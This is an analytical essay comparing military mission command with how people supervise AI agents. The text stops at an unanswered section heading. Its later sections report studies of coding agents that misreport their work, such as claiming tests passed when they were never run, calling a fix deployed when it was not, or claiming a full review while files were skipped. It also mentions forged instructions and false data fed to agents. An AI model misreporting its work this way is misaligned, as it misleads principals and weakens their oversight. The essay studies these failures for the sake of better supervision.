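# Whether the fog-and-friction rationale for mission command applies to AI agents

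## What is mission command, and why did fog and friction call for it?

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits of a task and the subordinate decides how to achieve the purpose. The opposite practice is detailed command, in which the superior prescribes how to do the task and keeps most decisions. Most Western armies now promote mission command and trace it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, according to *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012). The usual justification is that war is too uncertain, and battlefield communication too slow and unreliable, for anyone to direct everything from the centre.

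People who use AI agents face a similar choice about how much to leave to the agent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. Whether the military argument for mission command can guide that choice depends on the reasoning originally behind it.

Mission command relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Under the US Air Force's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2023), the commander directs the "what" and the "why", and the subordinate devises the "how" within the commander's constraints. Letting the subordinate make a decision without prior approval is called delegation.

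Suppose a division has to cross a river at noon, and its commander sends a company ahead to protect the bridge. A detailed order might read: "Leave at 04:00 by the mill road. Dig in on the hill east of the bridge by 06:00. Fire on any enemy on the east road." A mission command order might read: "The division crosses the bridge at noon. Keep the enemy from interfering with the crossing. Do not damage the bridge." If the enemy appears on the north road instead, a captain with the detailed order must either stay on the wrong hill or disobey, while a captain with the mission command order can move. But the detailed order lets everyone else know where the company will be, which matters if the division's artillery plans to shell the next hill.

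### Fog and friction in Clausewitz

The classic argument takes its vocabulary from *On War*, by the Prussian general Clausewitz, published in 1832 after his death. Clausewitz uses "friction" to mean what separates real war from war on paper. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, four or five leagues by post-horse on a good road. At the last station but one, there are no horses, or only bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and darkness, and the traveller is glad to reach even a miserable lodging. The example shows how ordinary mishaps can make an easy journey hard.

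Friction means the accumulated mishaps and delays that make simple plans hard to carry out. These multiply in an army because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can hold up the rest. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Unlike friction in a machine, which occurs at a few known points where an engineer can allow for it, friction in an army occurs everywhere and mixes with chance, so nobody can calculate it beforehand.

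Fog is uncertainty about what is happening, caused by missing, late or false information. In his chapter on information, Clausewitz holds that most reports in war are false or doubtful. He considers a commander lucky if the reports contradict one another, because the contradiction prompts a second look. The danger is greater when each report confirms and enlarges the last, and fear adds to every one, until the commander makes a hurried decision that soon proves foolish. Elsewhere Clausewitz writes that commanders plan in a kind of twilight, which makes things look larger and stranger than they are.

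The pairing of "fog and friction" is a later invention. Kiesling (2001), writing in the US Army's journal *Military Review*, points out that Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war" and finds only one passage in which fog stands for war's ambiguities. The twilight passage, which mentions the effect of "a fog or moonshine", is arguably a second. Kiesling also argues more broadly that Clausewitz gave fog no special weight, and the text supports this, since it lists information beside danger, bodily effort and friction proper as parts of one "general friction". Keeping the two terms separate is still useful here, because a remedy for missing information may not prevent a battalion from arriving late.

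Clausewitz did not prescribe mission command, which is more awkward for the standard story. His remedies for friction are a strong will, talent and experience. The only "oil" he recognises is an army's habituation to war, with peacetime exercises that train the judgement of its separate leaders as a weaker substitute. He wants a chief who stands against false reports like a rock in the sea. A reader could fairly take this as a case for finding better generals. Daniel Hughes, in his introduction to *Moltke on the Art of War*, does find in Clausewitz a belief that local commanders need to act independently, but adds that Moltke carried the idea further. Moltke made it a working practice.

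### Moltke's directives

Helmuth von Moltke the Elder became chief of the Prussian General Staff, which planned the army's operations, in 1857. Guidelines from 1858 already contained what Hughes calls the hallmarks of Moltke's ideas on command: commanders should order as little as possible, and only what was practicable.

Moltke explained the reasoning behind this in his 1871 essay *On Strategy*. He argued that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it, so no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. The popular paraphrase, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is a slightly stronger claim. Moltke held his own view for the rest of his life. In a letter of January 1890, which the English military writer Spenser Wilkinson printed in *The Brain of an Army*, he wrote that a plan of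 campaign changes after the first great collision, and that success or failure there leads to operations nobody had intended.

If the plan will not last, detailed instructions for its later stages are useless or even harmful. Rosseels, a Belgian officer who studied Moltke's guidance on command, distinguishes general directives, which give subordinate commanders what they need to plan for themselves, from definite orders, which fix time, place and coordination. Moltke wanted both to be short and simple and not to reach far into the future. He also expected every headquarters to know the intention of the one above it, so that commanders who could not talk to each other would still be working from a similar understanding.

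Moltke reserved general directives for the upper levels of command. Below the corps, a formation of roughly 30,000 men, commanders issued definite orders. When he left a decision to a subordinate, he still monitored the result through a separate channel. The Prussian army placed selected young officers at the front to report directly to higher headquarters, an arrangement known as the "directed telescope".

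Moltke also had a reason for restraint that has nothing to do with fog. In a passage that Rosseels quotes, he says that a leader who continually interferes takes over other people's duties, more or less loses their help, and adds to his own work until he can no longer do all of it. This argument would hold even with perfect information and instant messages, because it rests on the superior's limited attention, meaning the time a person has to read, understand and judge what a subordinate does.

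The war of 1866 against Austria put the practice under strain. Moltke sent separate armies, spread over more than 500 kilometres, to converge on the main Austrian force in Bohemia. When operations there began on 26 June, he could reach the army commanders only by messenger. The telegraph link to them started working on 2 July, the day before the decisive battle at Königgrätz. Until then, the armies fought on their own within his general plan.

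Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded the First Army, ordered a frontal attack that exposed his left flank and nearly spoiled the encirclement Moltke had in mind. Moltke judged that cancelling the order on the eve of battle would only cause confusion, so he let it stand and told the Second Army, under the Crown Prince, to hurry towards the Austrian right. The next morning Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, asked him how large the enemy force in front of them was. Moltke replied that he did not know exactly, but that it was at least three corps and probably the whole Austrian army.

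On the First Army's left, General Fransecky of the 7th Division understood the plan better than his prince had. He saw that his task was to hold the Austrians in place until the Second Army arrived. He coordinated directly with a neighbouring division, without going through the headquarters above them, and pushed further than planned into a wood called the Swiepwald. His division lost 84 officers and 2,100 men and barely held on. But the Austrians concentrated two corps on the wood, which weakened the flank that the Second Army struck when it arrived around noon. Within hours, the Prussians had overrun the Austrians.

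Königgrätz shows how delegation worked when messages were slow and a subordinate understood the purpose, but it cannot show how much delegation contributed to the victory. Friedrich Karl and Fransecky both used their own judgement, and only Fransecky's served the commander's purpose. The Second Army marched more slowly than planned and arrived barely in time to protect the First Army's left flank. The Prussians also had breech-loading rifles, which fired faster than the Austrians' muskets.

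### The four conditions

The case for delegation drawn from Clausewitz and Moltke depends on four conditions. Each can hold without the others, so each needs its own test.

**The situation changes before an order arrives.** A report has to travel up, the commander has to think, and an order has to travel down. The enemy will act in the meantime, and the order will not reflect what they do. Clausewitz counted the enemy's "living reaction" among the peculiarities that set war apart from other arts. A statement of purpose stays valid longer than a detailed order because it depends on fewer particulars. In the bridge example, the order to dig in on the east hill fails as soon as the enemy changes roads, but the order to protect the crossing still holds unless the division gives up crossing.

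Writers on command turned this into rules for drafting orders. Martin Samuels opens a chapter on directive command and the German general staff with the rule that orders should avoid detailed instructions, especially when circumstances may change before anyone can carry them out, and should give the commander's general views instead. *Commander's Intent*, a collection of model orders with commentary, is stricter and says every order should be written as if the messenger carrying a revision will never get through. How much a delay matters depends on how fast events are moving. A day's ride may do no harm in a siege, but an hour's ride can be disastrous when two columns meet unexpectedly on a road.

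**Reports reach the commander late, partial or wrong.** Even if orders travelled instantly, the commander would still be basing them on a false picture. On the morning of Königgrätz, Moltke did not know how many corps faced him, though he was close enough to the front to ride there. When information is this poor, the superior's greater skill and experience add little to the decision. Delegation means the decision no longer depends on the unreliable reports, but this is an advantage only if the subordinate has better information than the commander.

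**A unit that escalates a decision, or refers it upwards, loses any opportunity that passes while it waits.** The US Air Force gives an example from near the Bosnian town of Bihac in March 1994. French UN troops came under heavy artillery fire and asked for air support, and two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes. Only the UN Secretary-General's special representative could approve a strike, and he spent several hours seeking a political solution before doing so. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime. By the time approval came, around midnight, there were problems with weather and communications, the crews had trouble finding the targets again, and the mission was cancelled.

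The first and longest delay at Bihac came from deliberation, which a better radio would not have shortened. So this condition, unlike the other three, can hold even when communications are perfect. The Air Force manual presents the case as a failure to delegate authority. That reading is plausible, but the representative was weighing whether the United Nations should bomb one side in a civil war, a decision that should not fall to a pilot. It is better to lose some opportunities than to let the wrong person decide. The German army, by contrast, treated indecision as a worse fault than a mistaken action.

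**The subordinate on the spot sees more.** Whoever is present has local knowledge of the particular circumstances, and much of it never gets into a report. Clausewitz thought judgement was far less difficult in the lower ranks, where the field of events is narrower and the facts are mostly visible. He thought the difficulty increased with each rank and was greatest for the commander-in-chief. This directly supports delegation, which lets the person who can see the facts make the decision.

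This supports only part of the argument, however. A narrow field of events is easy to see because it excludes so much. Fransecky knew the Swiepwald better than Moltke did, but Moltke knew how Friedrich Karl's attack fitted into the movement of the other armies, and Friedrich Karl did not. The commander's intent is meant to give subordinates a brief account of the wider picture, so that they can use their local knowledge for the right end.

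The whole argument also presupposes a competent subordinate who shares the commander's purpose.

### How Prussian was it?

Military manuals often present mission command as an inheritance from Moltke, passed down more or less intact. In the US Air Force's account, which is typical, he saw that "fog and friction" had made central control unworkable, and modern doctrine grew from that insight. Historians are much less sure, and David Stahel's article *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* surveys their disagreement. The German term "Auftragstaktik" first appeared in military publications in the 1890s, after Moltke had retired. Robert Citino describes an unbroken German tradition from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. Stephan Leistenschneider, who studied the early debates, found a bitter dispute that lasted into the twentieth century, in which one party of officers argued that modern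 infantry attacks were too complex to leave to individual discretion and needed uniform drill.

Practice was uneven as well. In August 1870, during a war that supposedly shows the Prussian method at its best, General von Goeben remarked that he had to keep telling his subordinate generals to act independently. Marco Sigg, who studied how the German army applied the idea up to 1945, found little of it at the lower tactical levels. He found plenty among senior commanders, who often used it as cover for ignoring the intent of their orders. Stahel concludes from this work that mission command never had a golden age.

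Fog and friction may not even have been the original motive for mission command. The royal order of December 1858 that encouraged independence in the Prussian army criticized superiors who intervene too early, on the grounds that this kills their officers' enjoyment of the service and prevents them from learning to act alone. This is a case for delegation as training, and it would apply even if commanders had clear information and reliable communications.

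Because the Prussians practised mission command so patchily, their victories cannot prove that it works. The argument for it may still be sound, but that depends on the four conditions, which may not always hold. Between the world wars, German officers were already asking whether radio had removed the need for so much independence.

### AI agents and their supervisors

An AI agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that customers cannot complete their payments and asks it to fix the fault. The agent consists of an AI model and software that gives the model access to tools. The model requests the use of a tool, for instance to open the shop's error records. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. The agent might read the records, search the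 program code, edit a file, run a test, edit the file again if the test fails, and put the repaired version online. Each of these steps is an action. Some actions, like reading a file, change nothing, while others affect customers immediately.

The surrounding software can log each action and its result. People can read the log while the work is still going on, though its usefulness depends on how much time they have to read it. The owner's instructions ordinarily reach the agent in moments. Moltke had nothing comparable to either, and how far the four conditions still hold in such a setting is a separate question.

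A person can supervise such an agent in three basic ways. One is to approve each action. Before each step, the agent shows what it is about to do and waits. Every step is then a check-in point, a moment when a reviewer sees the work and can approve, change or stop it. The owner keeps nearly every decision, as a superior does under detailed command, except that here the agent proposes the method and the owner only accepts or refuses it. The drawback is a stream of mostly trivial requests, which risks approval fatigue, the decline in care that follows when a person has to approve many routine actions.

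Another way is to let the agent run while a person watches the log and interrupts if something looks wrong. This requires fewer decisions but steady attention, and it works only while the person can keep up. An agent that edits forty files in a minute is acting at machine speed, which is faster than a person can follow or interrupt step by step, so the person reads about edits the agent has already made.

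The last option is to review afterwards. The owner states the purpose and the limits at the start ("get payments working again, do not touch customer records") and examines the result and the log at the end. This comes closest to mission command. The owner has the least to do during the work, but catches errors only after they have taken effect. That is tolerable for an edited file with a saved copy and much less so for an email to every customer.

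Most arrangements can mix the three. The owner might let the agent read and test freely, require approval before anything goes online, and tell it to escalate (stop and refer the decision to its principal) if the repair turns out to involve customer records.

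## Did better communications bring control back to headquarters?

Since the telegraph, commanders have often used better communications to take decisions back from their subordinates, as we would expect if poor communications were the only reason for mission command. But the commander of an American task force in Iraq had excellent communications and delegated more than before, because decisions came up faster than he could make them.

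### Telegraph, helicopter and live video

During the Crimean War, a telegraph line linked Paris to the French army besieging Sevastopol, and Napoleon III used it to press his own plan of campaign on his generals. One of them, Canrobert, gave up the command in May 1855. His successor, Pélissier, received similar telegrams but continued the siege in his own way. The telegraph let the emperor interfere from Paris, but he still needed a general who would obey. Moltke later wrote that the unluckiest commander was one with a telegraph wire at his back, who had to account for his intentions at every hour.

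A century later, American officers in Vietnam had radios and helicopters. In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld describes how a company commander fighting on the ground might have his battalion commander circling overhead, with the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each could radio down to ask what was going on, so the company commander had to fight the battle and explain it at the same time.

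With live video from drones, commanders later no longer even had to be nearby. In "Tactical Generals" (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video of a compound that insurgent leaders had entered. The general decided that it was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and then chose the size of the bomb. He had a good reason to decide on the strike himself, since bombing houses can kill civilians and he would have to answer for it. It is less clear why he also needed to choose the bomb.

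A US Air Force reading guide to *Team of Teams*, a 2015 book on command, says that traditional organisations impose as much control as technology allows. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, judges that American efforts to give senior commanders a better picture, so that they could decide quickly from above, were mostly fruitless. These efforts also led headquarters to want more information, which junior commanders had to keep supplying. But a handful of stories about meddling generals cannot show how common meddling was, because such stories are more memorable than those about generals who did not interfere.

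### McChrystal's task force in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal took over the US Joint Special Operations Command in autumn 2003. His task force raided al-Qaeda in Iraq, a loose network that could replace its leaders quickly. He describes what happened in a 2013 Brookings Institution interview, *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command*.

At first the communications were poor. The force had 14 or 15 outposts, each with about 15 fighters, one intelligence specialist and a radio. The outposts could telephone and send email, but images and large documents took so long to send that nobody sent them. Instead, the teams put captured phones, computers and papers into sandbags or rubbish bags and sent them to headquarters, where they could sit unexamined for weeks. It could take two weeks to use the results of one raid to launch the next. By 2006, one raid could lead to a second and a third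 in the same night, against targets the force had known nothing about when the night began.

Much of this improvement came from sharing information more widely. McChrystal held 90-minute video briefings open to all 7,500 people in the command, according to ASIS International's *McChrystal focus on Empowering Frontline Decision Makers*, and then pushed decisions down to well-informed people close to the problem. An account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) describes this as separating information from control. Previously, whoever had the full picture also made the decisions.

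Shortform's summary of *Team of Teams*, the book McChrystal wrote with three co-authors, reports that requests to strike terrorist leaders could go as far as the Pentagon or the White House, and the target might escape during the wait. McChrystal recalls in the book that officers woke him at night to approve strikes, and that he seldom knew more than they did. His approval took time and rarely improved the decision. He replaced much of the procedure with a general rule: if an action helped the task force's effort, and was moral and legal, do it. Officers reported their decisions afterwards at the briefing, where his public approval encouraged others to act.

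McChrystal explained why in a *Foreign Affairs* interview, reposted on the military social network RallyPoint: "you can't centralize ten raids a night." Drawing on interviews with the task force's leaders, Shultz (2018) agrees in *The Irreducible Minimum* that waiting for commands from the top took too long.

He also had to keep out of operations that he could follow live. Fortune's *Gen. Stanley McChrystal on life after the military* (2013) quotes him as saying that he "never once talked", because a senior voice breaking in confused everyone. He presumably meant that he never talked to the teams on the ground, since he told the Brookings audience about a time when he did intervene. A drone he was watching through turned away from its target because its operator, in the United States, had seen bad weather coming and wanted to save the aircraft. McChrystal told him to stay on the target and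 let the drone crash.

The operator had made a sensible decision for the wrong purpose. McChrystal responded by seating his own liaison officers beside the drone crews, holding video conferences with the crews and inviting them to visit, so that they would know what the task force cared about. He later told the Senate that trust and common purpose were the foundation for everything else the force tried (McChrystal, 2016). Good communications helped him build both, but were not enough by themselves.

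### How much did delegation achieve?

McChrystal told the Brookings audience that his force carried out 18 raids in all of Iraq in August 2004 and 300, or about ten a night, in August 2006, a nearly 17-fold increase. He gave *Foreign Affairs* the same figures, in a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, and Shultz repeats them. ASIS International gives four raids a month in October 2003, which would make the increase 75-fold. Deloitte's *Joint Special Operations Task Force* calls the increase 17-fold, but it gives between 10 and 18 raids a month in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the ASIS figure.

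Delegation cannot explain all of that increase. By McChrystal's account, a raid used to need about 120 people, 20 to go in and 100 to guard and support them. Once drones could watch the surroundings, he could send the 20 alone and hit six targets with the people he had once needed for one. If the force used everyone this freed for more raids, the drones explain a sixfold increase, and everything else, including delegation, explains a further increase of a little less than threefold. Collins's *Dismantling al-Qaida in Iraq* lists several other changes, including better interrogation, more surveillance, faster work on captured documents and new teams drawn from several government agencies.

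The number of raids is also a poor measure of success. Serious attacks in Iraq kept increasing after the force reached 300 raids a month, and peaked at nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007. They fell below 200 a week by the end of 2009. Shultz attributes the fall to the raids, a new counterinsurgency strategy, 30,000 extra troops and the Awakening, in which Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda. A reviewer on War on the Rocks, a national security website, doubts that the task force's method was new, or that technology explains why the army took so long to adopt it.

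The case is still strong evidence for a narrower claim, that commander overload and high tempo were military reasons to delegate long before there were AI agents to supervise. The task force had fast, rich communications, but its commander delegated anyway because he had limited time for each decision and targets moved while he was deciding. Moltke's warning against constant interference also rested on the commander's limited time.

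The difference with AI agents is one of degree, but it is large. A commander overseeing ten raids in a ten-hour night has an average of an hour for each, while the owner of an agent that edits forty files in a minute has a second and a half per edit.

### Keep control low, or move it?

McChrystal's experience can look like an argument for pushing every decision as far down as possible. Shortform reports that he decentralised until it felt uncomfortable and thought that was the right amount. Van Creveld studied a much longer history and reached a related conclusion, that the most successful armies gave subordinate commanders considerable latitude and did not try to control everything from the top. Some American officers go further and define mission command as moving authority to the lowest possible level.

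Lythgoe, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army's staff college, thinks this is dangerous. His main example, taken largely from van Creveld, is the Israeli army. In the 1956 Suez campaign, Israeli brigades had little more than a mission and their commander's intent, and fought almost independently. They had mixed results, failed to support one another, and often fired on their own side. The army then gave more control to divisions and corps, and in 1967 it won quickly. One division in the Sinai succeeded by improvising its way along the coast after faulty intelligence spoiled its plan, and another succeeded with a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position.

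The comparison is suggestive, but the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning of the 1967 war, which would have helped Israel under almost any system of command.

Lythgoe also argues more generally that a commander's intent rests on a forecast of the situation. A statement of purpose may outlast a detailed order, but the forecast behind it also goes out of date, and units that began with a shared understanding gradually lose it. He therefore proposes "iterative" command, a cycle in which the commander coordinates the units, explains the intent, lets subordinates act on their own initiative and uses their reports to coordinate again. The commander can tighten or loosen control each time. Lythgoe insists that reporting is not micromanagement, because a commander who hears nothing cannot send help to a subordinate who has pushed too far ahead.

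Hill and Niemi (2017) argue in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that the fog argument treats the limits of past technology as permanent. Facts about a battle now reach headquarters easily, and in cyber operations the staff may see more than anyone at the front. The ability to work out what the facts mean and what to do about them is still scarce. Under their "flexive" command, the decision should go to whoever can make the best choice in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. On Apollo 13, for example, engineers on the ground worked out how the astronauts could improvise an air filter.

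Hill and Niemi also list the conditions that should move control up or down the hierarchy. It should move up when strategic risk is high, problems are difficult, learning is costly and operations are few. It should move down when units need speed and adaptation, communications are poor, important information never gets into reports and there are many current operations. McChrystal's task force fits this well. A commander could look closely at each of 18 raids in a month, but not at each of 300. But a strike on a terrorist leader carried political risk, which helps explain why requests for those strikes went to Washington.

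The trouble with flexible control is that the senior officer usually decides who holds it. Hill and Niemi themselves remark that better technology gives senior commanders a growing sense of being everywhere and knowing everything. Lythgoe concedes that army commanders tend to control too much. He cites research in which officers selected for the Army War College scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, a trait that goes with taking risks, and those selected for brigade command scored lower still. A firm rule in favour of delegation will sometimes leave a decision at the wrong level of command, but it protects subordinates from a superior who always finds a reason to step in.

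McChrystal himself mixed delegation with oversight. He let subordinates decide on raids, but he had them report to a common briefing and corrected the drone operator when it mattered. This is close to Lythgoe's cycle, with a strong default towards delegation.

### AI tools at headquarters

The same argument has started again over AI tools that sort battlefield reports, combine them into one picture and suggest what to do. An earlier round of the argument gives some reason for caution. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a 1996 prediction that mission command would disappear with the last non-digital company command. Western armies still promote mission command thirty years later, though that doesn't show that they practise it.

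Pessimists expect AI to strengthen the old temptation to control operations from headquarters. The US Air Force has published summaries of officers' papers on the question. Albanese (2025) argues that if every level of command has the same information at the same time, senior commanders may see little need for subordinates who act on their own. Corrado (2025) describes how superiors could see on their screens that a tactical commander has departed slightly from what they expected, and feel they have to step in. After enough of this, the subordinate would stop deciding alone. Yoon (2021) adds that large operations centres spread responsibility among so many people that everyone becomes wary of risk. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* reports that the French Army has already complained that some centralising digital tools slow down or discourage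 initiative.

Others think the same tools could help subordinates more than headquarters. McDonald (2025), in the Air Force's list, argues that a shared picture lets junior commanders act independently without losing touch with the rest of the force, much as McChrystal's briefings did. McLamb (2020) thinks AI could help them find and compare options quickly, but only if senior commanders explicitly give them the authority to choose. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, expect AI to supplement mission command, not replace it, provided the army educates its leaders for it. In their scenario, set in 2028, soldiers give a commander's intent to a swarm of machines, which would work only if the machines and the soldiers shared enough points of reference. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it doesn't test whether AI would have the effect they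 expect.

Hill and Niemi also raise the possibility that if the lowest units are automated and act together at machine speed, a junior officer nearby will be too slow to correct them usefully. The human decisions that still matter would then be those made beforehand and higher up the chain of command.

Much depends on whether the tools reduce the demands on a commander's attention. If software only delivers more reports, the commander will be as overloaded as McChrystal was and will still have to delegate. If it lets one commander properly understand ten raids a night, the overload argument for delegating them becomes weaker. A persuasive summary could also convince a commander that he understands a raid he has only read about, giving him the confidence to intervene without the knowledge to do it well.

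## Which of the original conditions hold for AI agents?

For an ordinary AI agent on a company's network, most of the first three conditions fail. The agent that repairs an online shop's payments gets its owner's instructions almost at once, and it can usually wait for an answer without losing anything. The software around it keeps an exact log of its actions, although the agent's own summary of them is much less reliable. (Whether the agent also sees more than its owner, the fourth condition, is a separate matter.)

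### Delay

Moltke's orders in Bohemia went by messenger, but a person can correct an agent in about the time it takes to type the correction. People do send corrections in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026 about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and even a turn that long leaves plenty of time to change an instruction.

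An agent's situation also changes less by itself. Clausewitz's commander faced an enemy who reacted, whereas program code mostly stays as it is until a colleague edits it. An agent can still miss a colleague's changes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported its fix was already in a pull request, a set of changes submitted for inclusion in the main program. In fact, the project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. But the agent could have looked this up, whereas Friedrich Karl had no way to look up what Moltke was thinking.

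The remaining delay comes mostly from the principal. A question an agent asks at midnight arrives in a fraction of a second, but the principal may not answer until breakfast. Delegating more to the agent would save those hours, but so would having a colleague on night duty. An agent can also do a great deal while someone types a correction, but that problem comes from the agent's speed rather than from poor communications.

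The US Air Force acknowledges in its mission command manual that its operations have been centralised for decades. It expects to decentralise largely because future enemies may disrupt its communications, a threat few company networks face.

### Reports

Clausewitz's commander had only doubtful reports, but an AI agent's principal also has a log of the agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that the agent does not write this log, so anyone can use it to check the agent's own account. The log serves the same purpose as Moltke's directed telescope, provided the agent cannot edit it.

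But people usually read the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared summaries with logs using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this omission is harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. It is more serious when an agent claims success without having done what would justify the claim. One agent wrote in its summary that all tests had passed, but it had only searched through the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to estimate how often this happens, but it agreed poorly with human judgement, so they drew no conclusion from its figures.

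Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. The tests and the healthy service were real, so a quick look at either would have reassured the owner. The 37% depends on the researchers' own reading of the records. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels.

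Controlled tests on recent models suggest the same. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on twelve models a set of files to review, for example in a security audit, and asked them to report what they had covered. Each model could handle the text of all the files at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

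So the second condition still holds for a principal who reads only the summary, and mostly fails for one who checks the log. It still holds in part for the latter because a log contains only what the agent did and what its tools returned. Yang and colleagues also studied 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and could not classify 56 because the records did not establish the state of the work. Similarly, even a perfect log of the payment repair may not show whether customers can now pay until someone makes a test purchase.

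### Stopping to ask

The French troops at Bihac were under fire while they waited for a decision. An agent that stops to ask which of two designs the owner prefers is under no such pressure, and its half-finished edits can sit safely in a separate copy.

Agents already stop quite often. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were requests for approval. Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories, and the figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments.

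Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would seldom have to wait. The share is probably higher in some kinds of work, because the sample counts individual actions and so gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many small edits.

Stopping does burden the person who has to answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault to avoid, because they make the model annoying and less useful. The military had a different reason for asking fewer questions, which was that opportunities were lost while waiting for an answer.

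The military reason applies again in emergencies. If the shop cannot take payments, it loses sales every minute, and an intruder can keep copying customer records while the owner sleeps. Anthropic's sample includes agents that trade cryptocurrency and agents that respond to fires, though some of these may be simulations. Stopping halfway can also do damage. If an agent stops after converting half a database to a new format, the shop may be unable to use either half.

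In such cases the agent needs some authority in advance, but not necessarily much. The owner can let it take the payment page offline or disconnect the affected computer, while keeping the remaining decisions. These actions give the owner time to decide, and the owner can reverse them in the morning, unlike the air strike requested at Bihac.

### Unavailable and unread information

Moltke had no way to count the Austrian corps on the morning of Königgrätz, however carefully he read his papers. But an owner who doesn't know that their agent never ran the tests can find out by searching the unread log for the command that runs them.

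The classic argument for mission command is about information that commanders can't get. With a logged agent, the usual problem is that the information is available but nobody has read it. Armies had unread information too, such as the captured documents in McChrystal's sandbags.

Unavailable information and unread information call for different responses. A commander who lacks information can send out scouts or leave the decision to someone who has it, but if the information is merely unread, somebody has to read it. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares an agent's report with its log, which was possible only because the log already contained the evidence. Measured against the team's own labels, the program caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

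Reading the record may still not be enough, even for someone who has the time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an overseer has to follow the model's written reasoning, choice of tools, changing plans and exchanges with other software. This information is dense, arrives quickly and is scattered across several places. Drawing on earlier research rather than a new experiment, they argue that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

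A case from Yang and colleagues shows how this happens. A user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added instructions to create them and reported that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user complained. Its routine skipped anything that began with a comment, and every database command came after a comment, so none of them ran. The mistake was in the code all along, but a user could easily have read the code without spotting it.

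Often nothing prompts the principal to check, either. Contradictory reports made Clausewitz's commander check, whereas a confident summary backed by real test results discourages checking. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The survey didn't measure how hard the failures were to notice, but the users' opinions fit the cases above.

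### What the agent does not know

Fog in Clausewitz hides the battlefield from the commander. With agents, some of the most important missing information is in the principal's head.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research group head who has an agent handle her email. It processes dozens of items an hour, answering routine messages, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. Human assistants learn from training and conversation what she would never think to write down, such as which results are confidential and how to treat a long-standing collaborator. The agent has no reliable way to learn these things, so she has to state them explicitly.

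An agent can guess the intent behind an instruction, and its developers want it to. *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a business that tells the model to reply only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have cared about the formality or about the English. The model should work out which is more plausible and, if it cannot tell, might reply in both languages. This works well when a wrong guess does little harm. For military robots, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) claims more cautiously that a machine can have a working model of the commander's intent without the understanding people share, and that a commander can learn to rely on it within set bounds.

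Unlike a commander who is unsure of the enemy's position, an agent that is unsure what its principal wants can ask them. But the agent first has to recognise that it is guessing, and the principal may not know the answer until they see a result that is plainly wrong.

The agent may also have false information. Someone may forge an instruction, and *Claude's Constitution* tells the model to be wary of messages that claim, without verification, to come from the business or from Anthropic. The model can be less wary of messages that ask for more caution, since a forged order to be careful usually does little harm, though a forged order to stop could do a lot during an outage. In *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), retired US Army colonel John Herrman warns that enemies will feed false data to military AI and create a "digital fog of war". Herrman co-founded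 a company that sells such systems, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this danger.

Principals can mislead agents by accident as well. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites three evaluations in which Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and their actions caused real-world incidents. An exact log is little protection against this, because it records the inputs an agent received whether or not they were true.

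### Would more delegation help?

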